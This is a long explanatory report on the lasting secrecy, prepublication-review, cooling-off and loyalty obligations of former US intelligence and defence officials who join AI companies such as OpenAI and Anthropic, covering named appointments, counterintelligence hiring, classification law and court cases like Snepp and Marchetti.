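# What officials still owe after moving between security agencies and AI companies: secrecy, review, cooling-off and loyalty

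## The people who move, and the obligations that go with them

Governments ask people who handle military and intelligence secrets to accept obligations that continue after they leave the job. In the United States, a person who leaves the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) or the Defense Department may have to keep secrets for life, submit a memoir to an agency before showing it to a publisher, and avoid certain contacts for a year or more. Former officials have long taken these obligations with them to arms makers, banks and consultancies, and they now also take them to AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop advanced AI models. People from the agencies are useful to these companies because the companies own technology that foreign governments want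 to steal and their own government wants to buy.

In this report, a former official is anyone who has left a post in an intelligence, defence or other security agency, whether they served as a civilian, in uniform or as a contractor's employee. The revolving door is the usual name for movement between government posts and the firms they regulate, buy from or work with.

### Who went where

The best-known case is Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who had led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks. He left government early in 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced on 13 June that he had joined its board and would sit on the Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board. Directors vote on the company's main decisions and owe it a legal duty of loyalty when they do, though they are not on its staff.

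Rob Joyce is an outside adviser to the same committee, not a member. He spent more than 34 years at the NSA, where he led the agency's elite hacking unit and finished as director of cybersecurity. When OpenAI (2024) set up the committee on 28 May, it appointed four directors and five of its own technical and policy heads as members, and named Joyce among the outside experts it would "retain and consult". Joyce has his own firm and several clients. The Aspen Security Forum's speaker biography, *Rob Joyce*, lists the committee among his current work, beside a post as security director at Nokia of America and advisory positions with Microsoft, the accountancy firm PwC and others.

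On 27 August 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of eleven people, seven of whom had held security posts in the executive branch. These seven include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; Dave Luber, who like Joyce had been the NSA's director of cybersecurity; Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defense; and Christopher Fonzone, once the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby had each run the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and Josh Hodges had worked at the National Security Council. The other four came from the Senate: former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, and two former advisers to senators, Richard Fontaine and Mike Kuiken.

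Council members advise and have no vote, though Fontaine also belongs to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board. Anthropic did not state the members' pay, hours or term of office. When they joined, Shanahan sat on the board of Leidos, a large defence contractor, and Hodges and Kuiken were serving on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The label "former" therefore fits Hodges and Kuiken only loosely.

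Ordinary employees attract less notice. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* article of 24 November 2026. Citing a person familiar with each company's plans, the article reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring the company's own staff. The summary gives no names or numbers for these hires.

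James Baker's recent appointment at Anthropic falls somewhere between employee and adviser. Defense One's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that he would be the company's "strategist-in-residence", leading analysis of how AI affects US institutions and competition with China. From 2015 to 2025 Baker ran the Office of Net Assessment, the small Pentagon office that studies long-term military trends. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Jim Baker*, he is also a senior fellow at that think tank, a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution and an adviser to the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

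On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, Secretary of the Army until September, would become its Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. He is to advise the company's leaders and outside partners, and help its teams understand what national security institutions need. In office, Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon away from custom-built software towards commercial products, according to Rogelberg (2026), *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*. OpenAI sells commercial software. Cooling-off periods, during which the law forbids certain jobs, contacts or payments for a fixed time after a post, exist for this sort of overlap, though it is no evidence that he had the company in mind at the time.

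Secrecy binds the director, the employee, the council member and the retained adviser equally, but their conflicts of interest, meaning private stakes or ties that could bias a person's judgement in a duty owed to someone else, vary a good deal. An employee is paid by one company and often holds its shares, while an adviser like Joyce has many clients, any of whom may want something from the government or from one another. A director has power over the company and a duty to use it in the company's interest. A non-voting board observer has a weaker position, which OpenAI has also used. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who worked in government at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would join its own board and be a non-voting observer on the board of the operating company, OpenAI Group.

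### What the counts cover

Nearly all the people named are chiefs. Two sets of figures give a wider view, though neither measures quite what we would want.

Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reported that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence (work against spies and disloyal insiders) by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. According to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, these figures come from Revelio Labs, a firm that analyses employment data, and OpenAI's figure rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. The Chinese word in that article can mean either hires or openings, so some of the 22 may be job advertisements. The figures cover people by the work they do, not where they came from, so a fraud investigator from a bank counts the same as a CIA officer. They are good evidence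 that demand for these skills has risen fast, but weak evidence of how many former officials have moved.

*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), last updated on 10 August, lists more than 100 senior former members of the Biden administration who have gone to the AI industry. The Revolving Door Project, a left-wing advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in the executive branch, compiled the list. Its researchers searched for former executive branch staff who now work for AI firms or sit on their boards, judged seniority by title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

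That is a reasonable method for finding names, but the total needs some care. The researchers count chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and firms that invest in AI start-ups as part of the industry, along with the companies that develop advanced models. They also include officials from every part of the executive branch, so many of the 100 never held a security post. The group chose Biden's staff because it expects them to hold power again under a future Democratic president, which leaves out people such as Driscoll who served under Trump. Its language is openly hostile ("AI oligarchs", "propagandists"). None of this makes the names wrong, but the figure cannot serve as a rate because the group does not report how many senior officials left in the same period and went elsewhere.

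No public count covers the junior and middle-ranking analysts, engineers and linguists who leave an agency after five or ten years, or the contractors' employees who did the same work beside them. Some of them may be impossible to count, since the CIA does not disclose who worked for it under cover. A former chief brings contacts and standing, but a former engineer is likelier to bring detailed, recent knowledge of how a classified system works, so the evidence on movement is thinnest where the risk to secrets may be largest. People also go the other way. Small Wars Journal (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in June that about six Anthropic engineers were working on site at the NSA.

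### Why companies hire them, and why they go

Espionage is the reason the companies give most readily, and it is a real one. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Some former employees were not surprised. Staff had raised concerns about the company's security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). In the stock market filing that Constantin quotes, Anthropic said it expected to keep encountering job applicants with false identities. Huxiu recounts that, in a test Anthropic had invited, a security firm's AI agent got in through outside suppliers' software and took under twelve hours to reach the company's meeting notes, salaries and internal messages about its most advanced models, though it did not reach the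 models themselves. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (5 December 2026) reported that assessments had put both companies below Level 3 on RAND's scale of protection for AI models.

The job advertisements that Huxiu describes show what this defence involves. OpenAI wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, for a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares. Early in 2024, OpenAI's nearest equivalent job required three years' experience and paid $140,000 to $275,000. Anthropic wanted an engineer who could demonstrate deep knowledge of a particular state-backed or criminal hacking group, and an internal risk investigator who would conduct sensitive interviews with staff. Few people gain this kind of experience outside intelligence and police work.

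Much of the work is directed at the companies' own employees. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a leak inquiry. Its security team opened the researchers' private phones during the inquiry, according to press reports repeated by Huxiu. The three denied leaking. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part in the dismissals.

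Another reason for the hiring is government sales. Anthropic announced its council alongside a list of public contracts, including a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, and asked the members to find "high-impact applications" in fields such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. In February 2026 its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Defense Department's newer name, that the company had been the first among its rivals to put models on the government's classified networks. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) linked the hiring to the companies' falling appeal on the stock market, which makes public contracts more valuable to them. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that the Driscoll appointment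 continued a trend of hiring significant officials to strengthen OpenAI's relations and business with agencies.

Companies also want access to policymakers and the respectability of a trusted name. OpenAI appointed Nakasone to its board soon after former senior staff, including Jan Leike, who had helped lead its long-term safety work, accused it of putting speed before safety. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* read the appointment as an attempt to convince sceptics, and quoted Senator Mark Warner, then head of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who called Nakasone a "huge get". Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* criticised the same motive, arguing that OpenAI should not use worries about AI safety to push the appointment through. Dardari's (2026) *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, written for the Revolving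 Door Project, argues that companies want benefits ranging from lax regulation to lucrative contracts.

The mix of these motives varies, and the role is usually a better guide to it than the press release. A head of corporate security is hired to stop theft, while a counsellor for military modernization is hired at least partly to help the company work with militaries. Sales poorly explains Baker's hiring. In March 2026, two months before he joined, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because its executives would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous weapons, and the company was being removed from federal service under a presidential order.

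Most of what the officials have said about their reasons for moving appears in announcements that their new employers wrote, so it is poor evidence. Nakasone spoke of a mission close to his own values, and Driscoll of helping the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly. Baker was more specific in his interview with Defense One. He wanted to work on whether present institutions can survive AI systems that improve themselves, and said this was one of the questions that had brought him to Anthropic.

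Money must be part of the reason people move. Huxiu reports that heads of security earn between $1 million and $4 million a year, including shares. Some people also had little reason to stay. The Trump administration closed Baker's office in March 2025 and reopened a smaller version that October, and Driscoll left after widely reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Even the Revolving Door Project acknowledges that cuts to the civil service may have pushed out officials who had planned to stay, though it adds that they could have found work outside AI.

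### Classified information and clearances

Most of the duties these people still have after they move depend on the information they have seen. The United States classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security. Under Executive Order 13526, information is Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. The United Kingdom's three levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret.

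Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is classified information about intelligence sources and methods, which agencies keep under extra controls. These controls are separate from the three classification levels, so a person with access to Top Secret papers still needs specific approval to see SCI. Everyone who works at the NSA needs that approval, so Nakasone, Joyce and Luber all had it.

A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The holder must also need the particular information for their work. People cannot apply for a clearance themselves, because an agency, or a contractor with the government's approval, has to sponsor them. Access ends when the post does, but a new sponsor can usually revive a recent clearance without starting over. This is why OpenAI's advertisement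 lists a clearance as if it were a professional qualification, and why the government has leverage over people who no longer work for it. The promise of secrecy still binds them after they lose access.

### What can go wrong, and which duties remain

The rules for former officials aim to prevent leaked secrets and bought influence, but they can also worsen silence on matters the public needs to hear about.

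A former official can leak secrets by accident, without stealing a file. Suppose a former analyst takes a job at Anthropic tracking a state-backed hacking group. Some of what she knows about the group comes from published reports and some from intercepted messages, and after ten years she may not remember which is which. Her job also involves exchanging information with other companies, and an ordinary helpful remark in a meeting with them could disclose a source.

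A firm can gain influence when a former official it has hired calls old colleagues on its behalf, or when an official still in office goes easy on a possible future employer. Favouritism by a serving official is much harder to detect, because it requires no contact and perhaps no conscious intention. Both contracts and regulation can be affected. Tester, for instance, chaired the Senate subcommittee that oversaw about $800 billion in defence and intelligence spending before he joined Anthropic's council.

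Silence by former officials is even harder to detect. In the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the public had a clear interest in knowing what agencies would do with Anthropic's models if they could use them freely. Former officials are among the few people outside government who could judge that, but the law forbids them to disclose the classified part of what they know. Those who work for an AI company have another reason to stay quiet, because the agencies are customers. Stricter secrecy duties and wider review of what former officials write reduce leaks, but they also mean the public hears less from the people who know most.

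Five kinds of obligation last beyond the job. For the United States they are, in outline:

| Obligation | Where it comes from | Who enforces it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The secrecy agreement that a person signs to get access to classified information, and criminal law | The Justice Department, through prosecutions and civil suits | For life, unless the government declassifies the information |
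| Submission for review before publishing | Clauses in the agreements for SCI and in those of particular agencies, such as the CIA | The agency reviews the text; the Justice Department can sue for the author's earnings | Usually for life |
| Limits on jobs and contacts | Federal conflict-of-interest statutes, with extra rules for senior defence officials | The Justice Department; agency ethics officers give advice | One or two years for most limits; permanently for specific matters, such as a contract, in which the official took a substantial part |
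| Duties to a former company, for people who enter government | Confidentiality and share agreements, trade-secret law, and government ethics rules | The company, through the courts; ethics officers inside government | Confidentiality while the information stays secret; recusal (stepping aside from a decision) commonly for a year, or while the person keeps the shares |
| Informal loyalty to a former employer, its people or its mission | No contract or law: friendship, conviction, the hope of further work | Nobody formally; former colleagues by their approval or disapproval | No fixed end |

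## The lifelong promise of secrecy

New officials promise secrecy before they have seen any secrets. In the United States the promise is a contract, and many of the former officials who now work with AI companies will have signed several. The NSA's counterintelligence office makes sure every recruit signs three, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026). They are Standard Form 312, which covers all classified information, Form 4414, which covers sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and the agency's own Security Agreement. The CIA also has its own agreement.

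### What the signer agrees to

Standard Form 312 is the most common of these contracts. It applied to nearly 5 million people with clearances when the government revised it in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists article *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. The form begins by defining classified information broadly, to include unmarked information, spoken remarks and some information that officials have not yet decided whether to classify. A former analyst therefore cannot excuse a disclosure by saying she never saw the information marked as classified.

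In paragraph 3, the signer promises never to "divulge" classified information unless they have officially verified that the government has authorised the recipient to receive it, or have written permission from the responsible agency. Signers who are unsure whether a fact is classified must check with an authorised official before disclosing it.

Verifying that someone may receive classified information means checking more than their clearance. ISOO's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, a guide from the office that oversees classification across the government, lists three conditions for access: a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know the information for official duties. Two former NSA colleagues who meet again at OpenAI may both have active clearances, but they rarely need each other's old secrets for official work, so they generally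 may not discuss past classified operations.

Under paragraph 8, the obligations apply during the period of access and "at all times thereafter" unless the government releases the signer in writing. Form 4414 and the CIA agreement contain the same phrase. The obligations therefore continue after the signer retires or the clearance lapses.

Form 4414 is stricter about doubt. Anyone with reason to believe that information might be SCI, or derive from it, must consult the agency that last gave them access, even long after leaving. The CIA agreement covers classified information obtained through service with the agency, and only the director or the director's representative can grant a release. Both contracts also require prepublication review. NSA policy describes a nondisclosure agreement as a "lifetime obligation" and requires signers to get approval before confirming or denying information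 about the agency that has appeared in public.

Congress requires every federal nondisclosure agreement to state that it does not override a person's legal right to communicate with Congress or to report lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or a specific danger to the public to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog). General whistleblower law protects some disclosures to the press, but not disclosures of information that must stay secret under an executive order. A former official at Anthropic who believed that an agency was misusing an AI model could therefore take classified evidence through secure channels to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but not to a newspaper or Anthropic's own board.

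The NSA has been careless about this passage. Standard Form 312 and Form 4414 both contain it in full, but the inspector general's staff found five agreements written by the NSA itself that did not. The Security Agreement had part of it, and the other four did not mention whistleblowers. The agency could not produce a list of its agreements, so there may be more. Federal law forbids agencies to spend money on enforcing an agreement that lacks the passage, which may make the NSA's own agreements harder to enforce. The more likely harm is that people who signed them do not realise they are allowed to report wrongdoing. NSA managers have agreed to correct the forms.

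### Penalties

A person who breaks the promise can lose their clearance and any job that depends on it. The government can also ask a court to forbid a disclosure, and under paragraph 5 of Standard Form 312 signers assign to the government in advance anything they earn from an unauthorised one. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed the government to take the former CIA officer Frank Snepp's earnings from a book he had not submitted for review. Paragraph 5 covers "remunerations" as well as royalties, so it could apply to a salary if the government showed that the pay resulted from a disclosure, though the well-known cases concern books.

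The criminal law applies whether or not a person has signed anything. These are the main statutes:

| Statute | What it forbids | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 793 (part of the Espionage Act) | Wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it, or wilfully keeping it | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 794 (part of the Espionage Act) | Passing such information to a foreign government, with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in some cases |
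| 18 U.S.C. 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence, or using it against the interests of the United States | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | Removing classified documents without authority, with the intention of keeping them somewhere unauthorised | 5 years |
| Intelligence Identities Protection Act | Exposing a covert agent | 15 years |

Under Section 793, prosecutors must prove that a person who handed over a document did so wilfully. If the person disclosed information from memory, prosecutors must also prove that the person had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. People who move to AI companies mostly take knowledge with them, so this extra requirement gives them some protection. Section 798 has no such requirement for disclosures. Prosecutors need to show only that the information was classified, that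 it concerned codes or communications intelligence, and that the person disclosed it knowingly and wilfully. Most NSA work concerns these subjects, so the agency's former staff face more risk from a careless remark than, say, a former Army logistics officer.

### When a secret stops being a secret

The promise lasts for life, but the signer may repeat a fact once an authorised official has declassified it. Under Executive Order 13526, officials who classify information must normally set a date or event for declassifying it, up to 25 years ahead, and most records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at 25 years. Agencies can keep some information classified for longer, notably the identities of human sources. Nuclear weapons data falls under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which makes it secret from the moment of its creation, whoever produced it, with no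 expiry date. Part of the duty owed by Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, who ran the nuclear weapons agency and now advise Anthropic, therefore has no set end date.

Declassification timetables apply to records, but a former official has only her memory. She can seldom look up whether a fact she remembers has since been released, so in practice she has to ask the agency or keep quiet.

A leak does not release anyone from a promise of secrecy, because under the executive order, information stays classified even when someone has disclosed identical information without authority. For example, the NSA documents that Edward Snowden gave to journalists in 2013 were not declassified by being published. The rationale is that a foreign intelligence service reading an anonymous story has to allow for the chance that it is mistaken, out of date or planted, and confirmation from a former NSA director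 would remove that doubt. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby* (1975), a case about a book co-written by the former CIA officer Victor Marchetti. The court distinguished a reporter's speculation from a statement by someone in a position to know officially.

That argument is persuasive when a story is in dispute, but much less so when authentic documents have been public for years. In an AI company, it can also mean that the colleague who knows most about a hacking tool is the only person in the meeting who cannot discuss a newspaper article about it.

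### What the promise does not cover

Officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, if it falls into one of the order's categories (such as intelligence methods or the weaknesses of particular systems), and if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. The same appeals court held in an earlier case about Marchetti, in 1972, that the First Amendment prevents the CIA from enforcing a promise of silence about unclassified information.

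Former officials may therefore keep using their general skills. A former NSA engineer may still take apart software, explain unclassified government purchasing procedures to her new employer, and use her judgement about which problems deserve attention. She may say that a certain type of programming error is common, but not that a particular router has one if she knows this only because the agency found it.

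It is harder to decide whether the promise of secrecy covers judgement than whether it covers skills or facts. Someone who has spent ten years learning which techniques work has absorbed hundreds of classified results, and her sense that an idea is unpromising may come mostly from them. She may not be able to tell which parts of it came from secrets.

### Disclosing a secret and using it

The agreements restrict communication, chiefly through the verbs "divulge" and "disclose". The executive order defines an unauthorised disclosure as a communication or physical transfer of classified information to an unauthorised recipient. None of these texts contains a general ban on using a secret without revealing it, but trade-secret law forbids unauthorised use as well as disclosure. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state trade-secret law, even extends protection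 to costly research proving that a process will not work.

Failed research makes a good test of the gap. Suppose that a vulnerability expert at the NSA worked on a classified project that tried to train AI models to find flaws in a certain kind of device. The method failed, for a reason the team understood. A year after she joins an AI company, her new colleagues propose to spend several months and a large computing budget on the same method. She could respond in at least five ways, running from plainly forbidden to apparently lawful:

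1. She tells them that the NSA tried it, and why it failed. This breaches Standard Form 312 and, if the project involved SCI, Form 4414. If it concerned communications intelligence, she has probably also committed a crime under section 798.
2. She explains the technical reason and leaves out the NSA. This is still a disclosure if the result itself is classified, because a paraphrase of classified information is classified too.
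3. She says that she wouldn't bother with that method, and declines to explain. Her words convey only an opinion, but her colleagues know where she used to work and may conclude that the agency tried it and gave up.
4. She controls the budget and quietly funds a different project on its own merits. Nobody learns anything from her. She has used the secret and, on the wording of the agreements, disclosed nothing.
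5. She suggests a cheap two-week trial, which she expects to fail. It fails, and the team drops the method. The government neither owns nor controls the company's result, so the result is not classified (nuclear weapons data would be an exception). She may not tell anyone that it matches what the NSA found.

A harder case is a former official who gives an opinion based on a secret but doesn't explain it. The secrecy agreements do not deal with hints, and it is unclear whether she has communicated the secret if she could foresee that her colleagues would infer it. The answer probably depends on how she gives the opinion. An expert who gives a dozen unexplained opinions a week, some of them wrong, reveals little by giving one more. But if she adds that she has "seen this before", she is inviting her colleagues to rely on the secret, and a prosecutor or security officer would have much more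 evidence against her.

Section 798 comes closest to prohibiting someone from using classified information without disclosing it. It covers anyone who uses classified information about codes or communications intelligence "in any manner prejudicial to the safety or interest of the United States". But it applies only to those subjects, and only if the use harms American interests or benefits a foreign government to the detriment of the United States. Saving an American company from a wasted project would probably not qualify, though it might if the company used the time it saved to expose a tool that the NSA was still using.

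Other laws don't quite cover the problem. Section 641 of the same criminal code punishes people who convert a government "thing of value" to their own or someone else's use. Prosecutors used it against Richard Fowler, a former Defense Department employee who collected classified planning documents for Boeing, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. But Fowler passed on documents, and in 2022 another appeals court held in *United States v. Blaszczak* that advance word of a health agency's regulatory plans was not a "thing of value" under section 641. Federal ethics rules forbid employees to use nonpublic information for private gain, "whether through advice or recommendation", which describes the expert's conduct almost exactly. Those rules don't cover her, though, because they apply to current employees and she has left.

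The government could try a civil claim. In *Snepp* the Supreme Court treated a CIA officer as a fiduciary, someone trusted to put another's interests first. Under the general law of agency, a fiduciary may not exploit confidential information for a new employer, even after the relationship ends. No reported American decision appears to have applied this rule to a former official who merely let classified knowledge guide a choice.

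When the government has punished people for how they used their training, it has relied on other laws. In 2021 prosecutors charged three former American intelligence and military personnel under export-control and computer-crime laws. The men had worked on hacking operations for a company in the United Arab Emirates without the licence required to supply such services to foreigners. They agreed to pay more than $1.6 million to avoid trial. A former official who did similar work for an American AI company would need an export licence only if foreigners received the technology or the service.

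There are good reasons for the gap. Nobody can unlearn a result, and a ban on all use would amount to a ban on working in the same field. It would also be nearly impossible to enforce, since it would depend on proving someone's private reasons for preferring one project to another. In the example, it is not obvious that anyone is harmed, and the NSA might be glad that the company saved its money. Still, research that taxpayers paid for has given the company a lead of several months over a rival with no former NSA staff. The secrecy agreements protect the secret but do very little about this advantage.

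The expert can ask the NSA whether the point is still classified, and Form 4414 obliges her to ask if she suspects that it derives from SCI. The answer may come too late for a budget meeting, though. She can also recuse herself, but if she leaves the room only for this proposal, her absence is a hint. When she is hired, it helps to agree on a broad list of topics she will recuse herself from, before anyone has proposed anything.

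### Is a lifelong duty justified?

Defenders of the duty usually argue that some secrets stay dangerous for decades, that signers accept the duty freely in return for access, and that no individual can safely decide alone when a secret has become harmless. The duty should therefore last until the government lifts it.

Some secrets stay dangerous for decades. A source recruited at 25 may live another fifty years and may have children in the same country. Technical secrets usually go out of date sooner. An assessment of what the AI models of early 2024 could do in a cyberattack has little operational value at the end of 2026, though the methods behind it might still be valuable.

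The more serious objection is that a good deal of classified information was never dangerous. In 2004 Carol Haave, then the Pentagon official responsible for counterintelligence and security policy, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information did not need to be classified. *Shattering the Silence* (Scher-Zagier, 2025), an article in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, gives an example. When Rachel Cuda sued the CIA in 2023 over its handling of her report of sexual assault, the agency decided that its definition of sexual assault was classified and made her lawyer remove it from the complaint before he could file. This account comes from an interview with the lawyer, so it gives only one side.

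A defender of the duty can reply that the remedy for overclassification is to classify less, not to let each retired official choose which markings to respect. I think that is right, but former officials have little power to make that happen. The executive order encourages authorised holders to challenge a bad classification, and a person who has lost access is no longer an authorised holder. She can request a declassification review, as any member of the public can, but she has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it.

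People choose to work for the CIA, but their consent to lifelong secrecy is limited because they cannot negotiate the terms, and at 22 they cannot know what they will learn or later wish to say about it. Curlee (2026), in *The Censorship Machine*, an essay by a former CIA analyst whom the White House removed in 2025, points out that most national security work outside government also requires a clearance, so refusing to sign closes off much of a profession. The promise still binds, as a doctor's duty of confidentiality does, but these limits affect what we can fairly say the signer agreed to. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and a signer can reasonably claim that she never promised to help with either.

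The best argument for the duty is that former officials cannot safely judge alone what is harmless. A detail that looks harmless to someone who left five years ago may complete the picture for a foreign intelligence service that already has the rest, and she cannot know which current operations depend on an old method. This shows that she needs a second opinion, but not that it should come from the agency, which may have its own reasons for preferring silence. The argument also has little force in a meeting at an AI company, where she has to decide within seconds what her tone of voice will reveal and has no official to ask.

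The United Kingdom leaves even less to individual judgement. The Official Secrets Act 1989 binds people by statute, whether or not they have signed anything. Under section 1, a present or former member of the security and intelligence services commits an offence by disclosing, without lawful authority, any information about security or intelligence acquired through the job, even if it is unclassified and its disclosure does no harm. For other officials and government contractors, prosecutors must generally show that the disclosure was damaging. The longest sentence is two years, far below the American maximum. David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to the *Mail on Sunday* in 1997, wanted to argue that he had acted in the public interest. The House of Lords ruled in *R v Shayler* (2002) that the Act allows no such defence. It found this compatible with freedom of expression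 because Shayler could have taken his concerns to designated officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to six months in prison. Like the American rules, section 1 restricts disclosure, so a former officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, could probably use what he knows to steer a budget as freely as an American could, as long as he stayed silent. Hinting would be riskier for him, because the Act also covers statements intended to be taken as disclosures.

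### The nondisclosure form for all federal employees

In May 2026 the Trump administration proposed asking ordinary federal employees too to promise secrecy about unclassified information. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for the federal civil service, published the plan on 27 May in *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026). The draft covered "all non-public, confidential, or proprietary information" where the law already required secrecy, including information about internal operations, personnel matters, procurement and deliberations before a decision. Each agency could choose whether to use the agreement. OPM justified it by citing a series of leaks, including reports of planned immigration raids and advance word to newspapers of the January 2026 raid on Venezuela.

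The draft duties would have lasted for five years after a person left government, and violations could have led to criminal charges, according to *Trump Wants a Gag Order for Every Single Government Worker* (Rampell, 2026). Signing was nominally voluntary, but employees who refused could lose their jobs and, Curlee reported, be barred from federal employment for up to three years.

OPM maintained that the agreement recorded duties employees already had and created no new substantive restrictions. The environmental whistleblower group PEER (2026) objected that the draft also covered anything meant to stay private under "government-wide policy", which would let an administration create legal duties without a statute or regulation. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) argued that the restriction went far beyond classified information and the unclassified material that agencies already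 control.

The five-year term is the hardest part to reconcile with OPM's claim. The agency listed the federal ethics rules among the main sources of existing duties, but those rules bind employees. For most people who had already left, a general duty covering unclassified policy discussions would have been new.

In some cases, the May draft would also have affected moves to AI companies more than the classified agreements do. An official who drafts AI procurement rules may never see classified material, but OpenAI or Anthropic would value knowing which suppliers her colleagues distrust. For five years, she would have needed written approval to disclose that. She would have needed the same approval to tell the public about an unannounced plan to use AI models on citizens' records, unless whistleblower law protected her.

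OPM's proposed nondisclosure agreement for federal employees drew more than 31,000 comments, and in November two House Democrats introduced a bill to deny money for finishing or using it, Wagner (2026) reported in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*. OPM went ahead with large changes. Scott (2026) reported in *Over 31,000 Public Comments Later, Federal Employee Disclosure Form Still Draws Criticism* that the agency completed the form on 7 December 2026 as an "Acknowledgment and Certification of Nondisclosure Obligations" and had removed the five-year restriction on former employees. The form does not replace Standard Form 312 or any other agreement.

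Agencies may still require people to sign the form before giving them access to sensitive information, and those who refuse can be reassigned or dismissed if their job requires that access, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration lets agencies offer nondisclosure certification* (WDBO, 2026). OPM says the final text preserves whistleblower protections. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, which promotes a better civil service, warned that the form would still discourage lawful disclosures, according to Scott. Any such effect will fall mainly on current government staff, since the form no longer restricts what people may disclose after they leave.

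## Prepublication review: asking the agency before publishing

Besides keeping secrets, many former officials must send anything that draws on their old work to the agency that employed them before they publish it. In this process, called prepublication review, the agency's reviewers look for classified information and tell the author what to remove. The author must submit the text before showing it to anyone without a clearance, which at an AI company may include most of her colleagues.

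In Just Security's *A Step in the Right Direction for Prepublication Review* (2025), the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway call prepublication review the largest system of prior restraint (censorship before publication) in the country's history. The system applies to millions of former government employees, including Goldsmith and Hathaway, who once held national security posts.

### How the courts came to accept it

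American courts rarely allow prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Victor Marchetti relied on that decision a year later, when the government went to court to stop him from publishing. He had spent almost fourteen years at the CIA and risen to executive assistant to its deputy director. After resigning, he wrote a spy novel and an article in *The Nation* criticising the agency. He also offered *Esquire* and six other publishers a piece that, according to the government, contained classified information.

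He lost. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit noted that he had learned these secrets in a position of trust and had signed a contract to respect them. (The Fourth Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia, where the NSA and the CIA have their headquarters, so it has decided most of the leading cases.) But the court ruled that the CIA could withhold approval only for classified information that was not already public, and that it had to answer promptly, within thirty days at most. An author could challenge a refusal in court but had to bring the case himself. The court would then consider only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public, not whether it deserved to be classified.

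Marchetti next wrote a book with John Marks, who had worked at the State Department. The CIA demanded 339 deletions but, after meeting with Marchetti and his lawyer and reconsidering, still insisted on 168. Knopf published the book in 1974 with blank spaces in place of those passages. At the trial over the deletions, four CIA deputy directors testified that every deleted passage revealed classified information, but the judge found proof for only 26. He suspected that the officials had decided what was classified after reading the manuscript.

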